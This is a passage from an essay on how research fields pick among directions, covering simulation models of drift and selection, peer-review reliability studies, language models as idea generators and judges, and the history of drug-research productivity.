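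In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2009), Zollman argues that a community benefits from temporary diversity. It can get this by limiting who hears what, or by having researchers who start with strong opinions and are slow to change their minds. Either method works alone, but using both keeps the community divided indefinitely, so it never settles on the better option.

His historical example is stomach ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. Most researchers then gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The idea was largely right, but it took about thirty years to regain acceptance.

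### Where the advantage of sparse networks disappears

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated Zollman's simulations with a much wider range of settings. Zollman had given the two treatments success rates of 50% and 50.1%, with each researcher treating 1,000 patients per round. With such a small difference, the better treatment succeeds on fewer than half of its 1,000 patients about 46% of the time. If the better treatment's success rate is 52.5%, this happens only about 5% of the time. At a success rate of 52.5%, the paper found no difference in accuracy between a circle of ten researchers and a fully connected group of ten. At 51%, the difference was less than two percentage points.

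As the treatments became harder to tell apart, communities took longer to settle and were more often wrong. Fully connected communities lost more accuracy than the others. Giving each researcher fewer patients per round had a similar effect, because small samples are more often misleading. Larger communities did well however they were connected. With 100 researchers and the original difference of 0.1 percentage points, the fully connected community was right 99.12% of the time and took an average of 20 rounds, while the circle was right every time but took 1,977.

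Sparse networks therefore help only when the community is small, each batch of evidence is small and the options are nearly equal. A feedback-poor field may well meet these conditions. But Rosenstock and colleagues think hiding results is a strange remedy when good data are scarce. Researchers can instead keep exploring an option that looks worse, or demand more data before dropping it, while still using all the evidence they have. *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks* (Jonard, Reijula and Marengo, 2025) compares five ways to avoid settling too early, including larger communities and stronger prior beliefs, and finds that improving accuracy often takes a lot of resources.

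Rosenstock and colleagues also point out that no one has a good sense of which real communities resemble which models. A simulation can show that an effect might occur, which is a reason to look for it, but not that a particular field meets the conditions for it. For alignment, it is hard even to know what numbers to put into the model, because researchers have no shared measure of success to compare across directions, whereas the simulated researchers in Zollman's model all count cured patients.

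### When results carry no information

The results in Zollman's model are noisy but unbiased, so a community that keeps testing both treatments will almost always find the better one. If results carried no information, researchers would still change direction because a colleague was persuasive or a new student needed a project, so directions would spread by copying.

Population geneticists study a similar process called neutral drift, in which a gene variant that makes no difference to survival becomes common or disappears by chance. The analogy to research directions is imperfect because researchers can think about what they copy, but it lets us calculate how much a weak signal helps.

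The standard tool is the Moran model. Imagine a field of *N* researchers in which one person follows a new direction and everyone else follows the old one. At each step, a researcher picked at random gives up their direction and copies someone else's. If researchers copy the new direction *r* times as readily as the old one, the chance that it eventually takes over the whole field is

(1 − 1/*r*) / (1 − 1/*r*ᴺ).

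When *r* is 1, the chance is 1/*N*, because each researcher's direction is equally likely to spread to the whole field. The table gives the results for a field of 100 researchers.

| How readily researchers copy the new direction | Chance that it takes over |
|---|---|
| 10% less than the old one | 0.0003% |
| 1% less | 0.58% |
| Equally | 1% |
| 0.1% more | 1.05% |
| 1% more | 1.57% |
| 10% more | 9.1% |

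An advantage of 0.1% raises a new direction's chance of taking over only from 1% to 1.05%, because the direction starts with one follower and will probably disappear by accident long before so small an advantage can add up. As a rough rule, an advantage has little effect if it is much smaller than 1/*N*, so larger fields can make use of weaker signals.

The advantage in the formula is how much more readily researchers copy a direction than its rival, which may be very different from how much better the direction is. A direction might be twice as good as its rival and still have an advantage of only 0.1% if researchers can barely see the difference.

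In this model, producing more new directions makes the field switch more often, but doesn't make each switch more likely to be an improvement. Suppose one new direction in twenty is better than the current one, the rest are neither better nor worse, and each either takes over or dies out before the next appears. If researchers copy better directions no more readily than others, an average of one in every hundred new directions takes over. Two hundred new directions would produce an average of two takeovers instead of the one produced by a hundred, but in both cases only 5% of the directions that take over are better than those they replaced. If researchers copy better directions 10% more readily, that share rises to 32%, compared with 5.2% if they copy them 0.1% more readily.

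More attempts help when there is a signal. A better direction with a 10% advantage still disappears about 91% of the time, but if ten people independently propose it at different times, the chance that it takes over at least once is about 61%. This supports the optimist, since a field with a modest ability to recognise good work may need to come across the same good idea repeatedly.

Drift can also look like progress, because an outsider might easily assume that a field that has narrowed to a few directions has found out what works. Suppose 100 researchers begin with 100 different directions, none easier to copy than any other. On average, only ten directions remain after about 900 changes, or nine per researcher. If everyone reconsiders once a year, the field drops nine-tenths of its directions within a decade without learning anything.

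Complete agreement takes much longer, about 9,900 changes or 99 per researcher. A real field of this size is unlikely to drift into full consensus, because people will invent new directions and receive new evidence long before then. It is more likely to have a small, changing set of popular directions, whose popularity is weak evidence of their merits. *Cooperation, Creativity and Closure*, which models how scientists come to agree by communicating, also concludes that the consensus depends on the path they took to it.

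### When selection rewards the wrong thing

Drift happens when nothing reliably separates good directions from bad ones. If selection is strong and consistent but rewards something other than solving the problem, the field moves steadily the wrong way.

*The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath, 2016) simulates laboratories that differ in how much effort they put into each study. More effort means fewer false positives but also fewer studies, and so fewer publications. Laboratories that publish a lot are more likely to have their methods copied and to have students who start laboratories of their own. Over time, effort falls and a growing share of published findings is false. This happens because laboratories that happen to use quick methods have more successors, even though none of them cheats or plans to cut corners. Replicating other laboratories' findings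 slows the decline but does not stop it.

Smaldino and McElreath also reviewed sixty years of evidence on the statistical power of behavioural research, which is the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists. Power had not improved, although methodologists had repeatedly explained why it should. This fits the model, but publication incentives may not have been the only cause, because larger studies also cost more.

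In the Moran model, a good direction that looks unproductive is far more likely to take over a field under random drift than under efficient selection for output. For example, a direction might eventually solve a field's problem but produce papers slowly, so that researchers copy it 10% less readily than its rival. In a field of 100 people, its chance of taking over would be about three in a million. If researchers copied at random, the chance would be 1%, more than three thousand times higher.

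Adding directions doesn't change the average quality of the winners under drift, but it could leave a field worse off when selection rewards output. A longer list is more likely to include a direction that is excellent at producing papers and poor at everything else, and that direction will tend to win. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that alignment has this problem. Whether it does depends on what its researchers and funders reward.

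#### Selecting for apparent success

Researchers may choose the wrong directions even when they care only about the truth. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) ran 2,301 simulations of scientists trying to explain an artificial world with patches of regular structure surrounded by noise. Each scientist's theory was a small neural network trained on the data that scientist had seen. Scientists shared data and could copy parts of one another's theories. They could judge a theory only by its perceived success, meaning how well it fitted the data collected so far. Louis and Dubova could also measure its actual success because they had built the world.

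Theories generally looked better than they were, even when the scientists did not learn from one another, and the gap grew as the world became more complex. In communities that strongly preferred to copy apparently successful theories, the worst theories improved but the best became considerably worse. The correlation between this preference and the actual quality of the best theories was −0.57. The preference had almost no effect on average quality.

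Louis and Dubova then used an optimisation program to adjust how strongly scientists copied success and how complex their theories could be, so as to maximise perceived success. The resulting communities ranked at the 81st percentile for perceived success, but only the 32nd for actual success, compared with communities whose settings were random. The optimised settings combined strong copying with very flexible theories. Flexible theories can fit chance patterns in a particular dataset, so they look good and other scientists copy them.

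This supports the claim that progress depends on being able to tell what works, but a field can judge its directions well and still do badly if everyone moves to the leading one. In some simulated communities, the most influential scientists did have the better theories. Even there, strong copying was associated with worse top theories than no preference for success, with a median error of about 88 compared with 68. When everyone moves to the best theory available, few people are left to find a better one.

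Louis and Dubova caution that the outcome depends heavily on the structure of the world and on how scientists build theories, neither of which is known precisely for real fields. In each run, all the scientists also followed the same copying strategy, and each held only one theory at a time. Real researchers vary more, which may keep a field from converging so completely.

### Why agreement is weak evidence of learning

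A field that settles on a few directions may be learning, drifting or selecting for the wrong thing. If it is learning, funders should generally let people move towards the leading directions. If it is drifting, a better way to test directions is more useful than another direction. If it is rewarding the wrong thing, stronger selection will do harm until the rewards change.

A programmer can easily tell drift from selection in a simulation by running the same community many times. Drift produces different winners in different runs, while selection tends to produce the same kind of winner each time. To find out whether selection favours good directions, the programmer must also compare the winners with the truth written into the program. A real field has only one history, and its researchers do not already know the truth.

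If researchers in two countries seldom communicate but settle on the same direction, drift is a less likely explanation. But both groups may have the same publishing incentives or have read the same misleading study, so their agreement does not show that the direction works. This comparison is hard to make in alignment research because researchers share many of their ideas through the same forums and laboratories.

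### Keeping directions alive until a signal arrives

The simulations also support an argument for pursuing many directions. Settling on one too early is a failure of selection, and it is harmful because better evidence may arrive later. A direction that nobody can judge today still has value if a good test becomes available in ten years and someone can still apply that test.

Suppose a field has twenty independent research directions, each with a 5% chance of working. Choosing three blindly now gives it a 14% chance of keeping at least one that works, while keeping all twenty going until a decisive test arrives gives it a 64% chance. If the test has only an even chance of ever arriving, and the field must otherwise choose three blindly in the end, waiting still gives it a 39% chance, almost three times as high as choosing now.

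Drift reduces this advantage while the field waits. A hundred directions with the same base rate have a 99% chance of including at least one that works. Once copying has reduced them to ten, that chance falls to 40%. New directions can replace some of those that disappear, so a field that cannot yet judge its directions has a reason to keep generating them as well as to protect the ones it has.

Researchers must also be able to change their minds when the evidence arrives. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated a simplified version of the eighteenth-century debate about burning. In the phlogiston theory, a burning substance loses mass because something leaves it, while in the oxygen theory it gains mass by taking something in. The simulated observations first showed mass loss and later mass gain. Agents that kept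 both theories in mind switched to oxygen after a period of uncertainty. Agents with a single model revised only their numerical estimates.

This contrast is largely built into the simulation, since an agent with one model has no other theory to switch to. The simulation also gave agents the correct theory at the start, which a real field may not have. A less obvious result came from dividing the community into agents that observed mass and agents that observed how much gas a substance took up. Only the change in mass could distinguish the theories. In this run, burning always added mass, and every agent began with equal confidence in the two theories. When the two groups shared their predictions but not how strongly they favoured each theory, the gas observers came to prefer phlogiston. They favoured oxygen only when the mass observers also shared their confidence in it. Decisive evidence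 may therefore reach only one part of a field and fail to persuade the rest, even when the groups communicate.

AI tools may make it harder for a field to keep pursuing several research directions. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) simulates scientists who receive recommendations from an AI system. The recommendations speed up early progress but cause the community to converge too soon. In communities with a narrow range of expertise, a small benefit remains after convergence. In communities with broader expertise, the early gains often turn into losses because there is more useful diversity to lose.

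*How should we promote transient diversity in science?* warns that the mechanisms that keep many directions alive can also do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works. If a field pursues twenty directions and only one succeeds, the people working on the other nineteen are not improving it. And if the decisive test never comes, the field will have spent effort on all twenty and still have to choose without knowing which one works.

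The cost of preserving a research direction depends on how much of its knowledge is written down. If its methods are documented clearly enough for a newcomer to resume the work, the field can stop funding it and return to it when a test becomes available. If only a few researchers have the important knowledge, someone has to keep paying them or their students, perhaps for decades. A funder could reduce this expense by paying researchers to document a direction before they leave it.

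## Experiments on picking the better idea

People usually have to choose between research directions before anyone knows how they will turn out, so they rely on judgement. If their judgement is good, a field can keep adding directions while it waits for a decisive test. Psychologists, conference organisers and funders have tried to measure how good this judgement is.

Some of these studies measure reliability, which is how closely judges agree, and others measure validity, which is how closely their judgements match the outcome that matters. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes two hypothetical committees that would agree perfectly but choose badly, because both accept papers according to how many references they include.

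Disagreement between panels limits how accurate their scores can be, although agreement does not guarantee accuracy. If two panels make errors that are unrelated to each other and to the outcome, neither panel's scores can correlate with the outcome more strongly than the square root of the correlation between the two panels' scores. If that correlation is 0.25, each panel's scores can correlate with the outcome at 0.5 at most. Most studies measure agreement because researchers can compare two sets of scores immediately but may wait years to compare scores with results.

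### Choosing among one's own ideas

Advocates of brainstorming assume that a group with more ideas will end up using better ones. Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe (2006), in *Productivity is not enough*, tested this by asking groups to choose ideas as well as produce them. The experiment, detailed in Rietzschel's dissertation, *From Quantity to Quality* (2005), asked 138 students in Amsterdam, in groups of three, to suggest ways to improve the teaching of psychology. Some groups talked together, while in others the members worked in separate rooms and the researchers pooled their ideas. The groups that had talked together then jointly picked the four ideas they thought best, and the students who had worked separately each picked four on their own. A trained rater scored every idea for originality and feasibility without knowing which kind of group it came from.

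The analysis covered 42 groups. Students who worked apart produced an average of 57 ideas per group, compared with 27 for those who talked together. They also had 13 ideas that were above average in both originality and feasibility, compared with four. But the ideas they chose were no better. Neither kind of group did significantly better than a random draw from its own list, and having more good ideas to choose from made almost no difference to how well they chose. The students were still satisfied with their selected ideas, rating them at about 7 out of 9.

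The students may not have known what the researchers meant by a good idea. In a follow-up, 30 other students chose from lists that earlier participants had written, and half were told to look for originality and feasibility. Those students said they had used the criteria, but they chose no better than the rest. Both groups said they had picked ideas they would like to see implemented. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel, 2014), a review of this line of work, reports that people prefer feasible ideas to original ones.

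Of the experiments on judgement, this one comes closest to supporting the strongest form of the claim, that extra ideas are useless without selection. But the students knew which problems in their own course mattered, so their choices may have been sensible by a standard that the rater did not apply. The ideas also averaged only about 1.5 for originality on a scale from 1 to 5, so there were few very original ones to choose. Rietzschel describes two earlier experiments, one by Putman and Paulus in which the more productive groups chose more original ideas, and one by Faure in which they did not choose better ones.

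Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, asked 44 students from a product design course to invent products that students might buy. Each student took part in two arrangements. In one, four people worked together for 30 minutes. In the other, they worked alone for ten minutes and then together for twenty. Each group then had five minutes to agree on a ranking of its five best ideas. A panel of 41 business students rated the business value of the 443 ideas, with at least 20 ratings for each. Separately, 88 potential customers said how likely they were to buy the products.

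Groups whose members started alone produced an average of 28 ideas, compared with 12 for groups that worked together throughout. Their five best ideas were also better, by about 0.9 points on a ten-point scale. But among the five ideas each group chose, the advantage shrank to 0.3 points for customers' interest in buying and disappeared for business value. Groups' own rankings correlated with the panels' ratings at less than 0.2. In the model of backing the top scorer, a test with that correlation captures less than a fifth of the gain from a perfect test.

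The groups had better ideas and mostly failed to pick them, as the milder reading of the claim predicts. Some of the failure came from how they chose, since the rankings people made alone, before any discussion, matched the panels' ratings better than the groups' rankings did. A group might therefore choose better by collecting its members' opinions before they talk. However, the panels' ratings are also opinions, and nobody put the products on sale to test them.

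### When two expert panels judge the same work

The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, have twice tested the judgment of experts, rather than of students choosing among ideas they thought of half an hour earlier. Each time, they sent a random tenth of the submitted papers to two independent committees.

In 2014 the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers (26%). Each committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The sample was small, and Cortes and Lawrence estimate that the committees would agree on between 38% and 64% of accepted papers.

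The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, compared with the 35% expected if both had accepted the same number of papers at random. The number of submissions had grown more than fivefold since 2014, but the organisers found no sign that decisions had become less consistent.

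They also worked out what would have happened if the conference had been more or less selective.

| Share of papers accepted | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject | Expected if both chose at random |
|---|---|---|
| 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |
| 22.7% (actual) | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% |

As the committees become more selective, their agreement gets closer to chance. The bottom row covers only papers that a committee recommended for a talk or a special mention. One committee recommended 29 papers and the other 25, and three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that the committees also considered how widely a paper would appeal when making these recommendations, so they may be more subjective than ordinary scores. Still, a field that can back only three of sixty directions is choosing the top 5%, where expert panels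 seem to agree least.

When the organisers asked senior reviewers about papers on which the committees had split, 48% of the answers described a borderline paper that could have gone either way. In other cases the experts disagreed about a paper's value, or one committee had found a serious fault, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.59, so on the assumptions above, either committee's scores could correlate with any outcome at no more than about 0.77. That limit is easily high enough to allow useful judgement, but the agreement between the committees does not show that their judgement was useful.

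#### Reviewers of grant proposals

A grant proposal is closer to a research direction than a finished paper is, because the work has yet to happen. Pier and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, asked 43 reviewers to assess 25 cancer research proposals submitted to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Two reviewers' scores for the same proposal were no more alike than two reviewers' scores for different proposals. But these were all strong proposals. The NIH had funded 16 straight away and the other nine after revision, so the reviewers had to make finer distinctions than they would among a typical set of proposals.

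Other funders' records show more agreement. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, a trial of ways to train reviewers, reports agreement of 0.18 to 0.37 across nine programmes at the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 across six research areas at the Austrian Science Fund, on a scale where 1 is perfect. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among the experts who assess proposals for a European Union fellowship scheme, and suggests that the high quality of the proposals may be part of the reason. If so, reviewers may have given similar scores because nearly every proposal deserved a high one, without necessarily agreeing about which were best.

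Grant reviewers, like NeurIPS reviewers, agree more about weak work than strong work. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed about whether to fund 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. Reviewers who knew more about the subject did no better. Part of this gap is due to chance, because when reviewers consider only a few applications good enough to fund, even two who score at random will agree about most of the rest. The NeurIPS comparison is stronger evidence because it accounts for chance agreement.

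Nobody has found a simple way to make reviewers agree. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They tested factors including reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another, and most had only small effects on disagreement.

Disagreement can also be useful. *Registered report protocol*, the published plan for the Norwegian study, points out that reviewers bring different knowledge to a proposal and that no one can have a complete overview of a field. Cortes and Lawrence add that if reviewers will make mistakes, it may be better for them to make different ones, so that one kind of paper is not always rejected. Similarly, a direction that one funder wrongly rejects can survive if another judges it differently.

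### Whether high scores predict good results

Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence checked the 2014 committees' accuracy by counting citations to the submissions. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.05 with citations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones.

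Part of the difference arises because accepted papers have similar scores, which makes a correlation with citations harder to detect. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve, that the conference accepts the top quarter, and that scores predict citations equally well at every level. A correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers would then imply one of about 0.15 among accepted papers. The observed correlation is lower, at 0.05, but its standard error is also 0.05, so there is only moderate evidence that reviewers judge strong papers especially badly.

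Reviewers' confidence in their own assessments was the best predictor of an accepted paper's citations, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers felt more confident about clearly written papers, and that other researchers later found those papers easier to use. Reviewers' answers when asked directly whether a paper might have a major impact also predicted citations slightly better than the main score did, with a correlation of 0.16.

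*Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) provides the best evidence in favour of expert panels. It covers more than 130,000 NIH grants funded between 1980 and 2008. After adjusting for the applicant's earlier record and institution, Li and Agha found that a grant whose score was one standard deviation worse led to 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer follow-on patents. The reviewers had therefore learned something from the proposals beyond what the applicants' reputations showed.

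Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They kept only the 102,740 grants that scored in the top 20%, because the NIH now rejects most proposals outside that range. Among these grants, scores poorly predicted productivity.

Both findings can be true. Over a wide range of proposals, better scores go with better results on average. But individual results vary so much that a small difference in score is a poor guide to which of two proposals will do better, and funders with little money have to choose between proposals with similar scores. Neither study could follow rejected proposals, because the NIH did not fund them. Li and Agha's result also need not conflict with the lack of agreement that Pier and colleagues found, because a panel's average is more reliable than one reviewer's score and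 the grants in the larger study varied more in quality.

This counts against the strongest form of the claim, at least in biomedicine. Panels there choose better than chance, so extra proposals can bring some benefit, though it may be modest. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* quotes a review by Guthrie and colleagues that describes peer review as "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance". A funder could use reviewers mainly to remove weak proposals, then spread money among the rest without trying to rank them exactly.

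However, citations are a questionable outcome measure, especially in a field with little feedback, because they measure how much other researchers used a piece of work. Researchers tend to stop using work that fails a good test, but when no such test exists, they may cite a direction because it is popular. A reviewer who shares their tastes could then predict its citations well without knowing whether it works. A study like Li and Agha's would therefore be much less reassuring if someone repeated it in alignment.

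### Ratings before and after the work is done

A more direct way to check ratings of ideas is to have someone carry the ideas out. Chenglei Si and his colleagues did this with ideas for research on language models.

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers who work on natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with text. Forty-nine of them wrote research ideas, and a language model produced ideas on the same topics. Other experts scored all the ideas without knowing where each came from. They gave the model's ideas an average of 5.6 out of 10 for novelty and the people's ideas 4.8. But the reviewers did not agree much about individual ideas. When Si and colleagues split them into two halves and compared which ideas each half put near the top and the bottom, the halves agreed 56% of the time, compared with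 the 50% expected from guessing.

For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers gave 43 experts randomly assigned ideas, from either people or the model, to carry out. Each expert spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than those for the people's ideas on every measure, including novelty, excitement and effectiveness. The model's ideas lost their earlier lead, and on many measures the people's ideas now scored higher.

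Adding more reviewers would probably not have prevented this mistake, because the reviewers as a group overrated one source of ideas relative to the other. Their error resembles the shared bias in the mathematical model.

The second study's forty-three projects are too few to show much about any particular kind of idea, and a good idea could have failed because the person carrying it out made poor decisions. The final scores were again reviewers' opinions, although by then the reviewers had experimental results. Even so, a few weeks of work changed which source of ideas looked better. Where a short trial provides evidence about the real goal, a funder may learn more by paying for several trials than by asking more people to read the proposals.

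### Language models as judges

If people are poor at choosing between ideas, AI systems might do it better. In the 2024 study, Si and colleagues also asked language models to judge the ideas. The best model agreed with the human reviewers 53% of the time, slightly less often than the reviewers agreed with one another. Because this measures only agreement, the model could have been right in the cases where it disagreed with the reviewers.

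*ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested the accuracy of models' judgements with 500 questions about four areas of AI research. The models had to predict which of several directions would gain momentum, identify what was holding a line of work back, or recommend how a team should rank its options. They could consult only papers from before a cutoff date, most often the end of September 2025. Tian and colleagues scored the answers against what researchers did over the following months.

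Language models without access to papers scored between 0.59 and 0.63, on a scale from 0 to 1, for accuracy, meaning how well their answers matched later developments. Research agents, which searched the earlier papers and reasoned in several steps, scored between 0.62 and 0.66. The agents' answers improved more in persuasiveness than in accuracy. With GPT-5.2, for example, persuasiveness rose from 0.69 to about 0.74 or 0.75, while accuracy rose from 0.62 to between 0.64 and 0.65.

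Tian and colleagues based the persuasiveness scores on people's ratings of 1,200 answers. The raters agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.82 between pairs of raters, but an answer could persuade them and still be wrong. An answer could also use evidence well and reach the wrong conclusion. One agent ranked a proposed way of evaluating robots and similar systems last because the tools for it were immature. It supported this well with earlier papers, but the reference answer treated the same gap in evaluation as the most urgent problem to solve.

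When Tian and colleagues made the agents check that their evidence supported their final decision, the agents' answers matched later developments better, by an average of 0.028. The answers that had been most wrong improved more. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

The questions test how well a model predicts what researchers will do, usually within six months. A model could do well by learning what is fashionable in the field, and researchers may all move towards something that later fails. A higher score would therefore still not show that a model can recognise a direction that works.

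Work on ranking scientific hypotheses has produced similarly modest results. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes a benchmark on which a method that uses a model's confidence ranked hypotheses better than asking a model to judge them, though the method was still far from reliable. The benchmark used hypotheses that scientists had already published, so it may be a poor guide to how well the method would rank new ones. Ranking ideas one at a time can also hide a mistaken assumption that they all share, so DeBardeleben recommends reserving some resources for work that could expose it.

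### When expert intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors in judgement, while Gary Klein studied experts such as fire commanders who make good decisions under pressure. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they asked when each of them was right. They agreed that people can trust an expert's intuition if the environment is regular enough that the signs the expert sees are reliably related to what happens later, and if the expert has had a chance to learn those signs through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

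Chess players and experienced nurses who sense that a baby is becoming ill meet both conditions. People who pick stocks or forecast politics many years ahead do not, because the signs available to them predict too little. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to whether an expert meets the conditions. In a small example of this, the students in Rietzschel's experiment were pleased with choices that were no better than a random draw.

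These conditions would explain why reviewers seem better at recognising weak work. An incorrect proof or a missing comparison is visible on the page, and a reviewer who points one out often learns within days whether colleagues agree. A sound paper's importance depends on what other people do over many years. Reviewers seldom hear what became of the papers they rejected, so they have little chance to improve. This explanation is plausible, but these studies did not test it, since none varied how quickly the judges received feedback.

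The same person can have trustworthy intuitions about one task and not about another. An alignment researcher who has trained hundreds of models may be very good at guessing whether an experiment will run properly, because they find out within a week. That experience is much less reason to trust their sense of whether a research direction will work on superhuman systems, which nobody has yet been able to observe.

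Quick feedback can also teach people the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues with his fingers and did not wash his hands between patients, so he was spreading the disease himself. A funder who gives a direction a lot of money and then sees researchers join it and publish papers could make a similar mistake, because the money would have produced much of that growth whether or not the direction worked.

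## The record of other fields, with and without a good test

If weak selection limits progress, a field with poor tests should gain little from producing more candidates, and it should speed up when it gets a better test. The histories of several fields provide a rough check on both predictions.

### Drug research since 1950

Drug companies became much better at producing and screening candidates, and regulators counted how many succeeded. According to Scannell and Bosley, new methods in the 1980s and 1990s let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules in a year. The cost of testing a collection of compounds has fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s. Yet the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved fewer new drugs for every billion dollars, adjusted for inflation, that companies spent on research. That number halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, a roughly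 hundredfold fall.

Scannell notes in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that the number of drug approvals stayed at around 20 to 30 a year until about 2010, while spending per drug grew. This fits the milder reading of the claim, that extra candidates bring shrinking returns, better than the reading that they bring none.

#### Good disease models fall out of use

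Researchers choose which drugs to try in people by using disease models, such as infected mice or cells in a dish. The models for bacterial infections and high blood pressure, among others, predicted human results well and helped companies find good drugs. When the patents expired, these drugs became cheap, and companies had little reason to look for similar ones. They stopped using the models that had worked and moved to diseases such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancers, where the models are poor. Researchers keep using the poor models because these diseases remain uncured and they have no better models.

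On this account, the average predictive validity of the models in use can fall even if no individual model gets worse. In Scannell and Bosley's mathematical model, a small fall in validity can cancel a large gain in screening speed.

Companies also used to test drugs in people much earlier. Scannell and Singh point out in *The predictive validity crisis* (2025) that researchers discovered every major class of antidepressant by giving compounds to people and observing the effects. This was slow, but a drug's effects in people are a very good guide to its effects in patients. Today's screens are faster, but if the disease model is poor, they can also produce false positives faster, and companies then pay for human trials that fail.

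In 2018, companies had about 1,500 cancer compounds in human trials, although Scannell says that nearly everyone involved considered the laboratory models used to test them beforehand inadequate. A company can patent a new molecule, but once a new disease model has led to a successful early trial, competitors can pursue the same biological mechanism without paying for the model. Companies therefore have a stronger incentive to invest in more candidates than in better tests.

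Scannell and Bosley hypothesize that average predictive validity declined. The evidence is indirect, because nobody measured the validity of the models in use in 1950 and again in 2010.

#### Rival explanations

Cheap older drugs may have reduced productivity directly. Generics made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and now make up over 90%. A new blood pressure drug must be better than several good, inexpensive ones, so a compound that would have succeeded in 1960 may not be worth developing today. This would lower productivity even if every test remained as good as before. Scannell thinks the growing stock of generics is arguably the most important cause, but also that it pushed research towards diseases with poor models.

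Another common explanation is that researchers have already made the easy discoveries. Scannell and Bosley object that this is often circular, because people infer from the fall in productivity that the remaining discoveries are harder. They also think people underestimate how hard the earlier discoveries were. Many compounds and biological targets remain untried, but the remaining diseases may still be harder to treat.

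Stricter ethical and regulatory standards also matter. Researchers in the 1950s and 1960s experimented on patients in ways that would horrify people today. The new standards ended those experiments, which had been the most informative early test of a drug. That loss fits Scannell's explanation, but the standards also made human trials more expensive, however well companies chose their drug candidates. The available figures don't show how much of the hundredfold fall came from each cause.

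#### What genetic evidence did for success rates

Genetics offers a more direct check, because researchers can use it to compare programmes within the same industry. If people born with a gene variant get a disease unusually often, a drug that acts on the protein made by that gene may affect the disease. This evidence comes from people, so it avoids some of the problems of animal models.

*Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) examined 29,476 pairings of a drug target with a disease that companies had worked on since 2000. Pairings with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely as others to get from the first human trials to the market, and 3.7 times as likely when the support came from a catalogue of Mendelian disorders, which usually result from a fault in a single gene. In most areas of medicine, genetic support made the most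 difference in the middle and late stages of human trials, when companies find out whether a drug works.

About 10% of drug programmes that enter human trials win approval. If 5% of programmes have genetic support and are 2.6 times as likely to succeed as the rest, then about 24% of supported programmes win approval, compared with about 9% of the others. If every programme did as well as the supported ones, the industry would get 2.4 times as many successes from the same number of programmes. That is a large gain for one kind of evidence, but at a halving every nine years, it would undo only about eleven years of the sixty-year decline.

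Companies were hardly using genetic evidence to choose. Only 4.8% of the pairings in active human trials had genetic support, compared with 4.2% of those no longer in development, and the difference could be due to chance. This is partly because most of the genetic discoveries are recent. Drug programmes that started from genetic evidence took an average of 13 years from the discovery to the first trial. A better test may therefore take decades to change what a field produces.

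Most of the genetic support in the data came to light after the drug programmes had begun. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics*, a review, argues that this leaves it unclear how much companies would gain by using genetics to choose targets in advance. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, found that genetic evidence predicted later successes for Mendelian disorders. The advantage of using other genetic evidence in advance is less certain.

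Type 2 diabetes shows the difference between having more candidates and having better evidence about them. Two large studies raised the number of genes linked to the disease from 217 to 862. Minikel and colleagues then counted how many were targets of marketed drugs. Of the 19 genes with Mendelian evidence, four (21%) were. Among genes with only the weaker statistical evidence, marketed drugs targeted one of the original 217 and two of the 645 new ones, both under 0.5%. The longer list contained additional targets that work, but someone choosing from it without other evidence would nearly always pick a gene that no marketed drug targets.

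#### Productivity in 2025 and 2026

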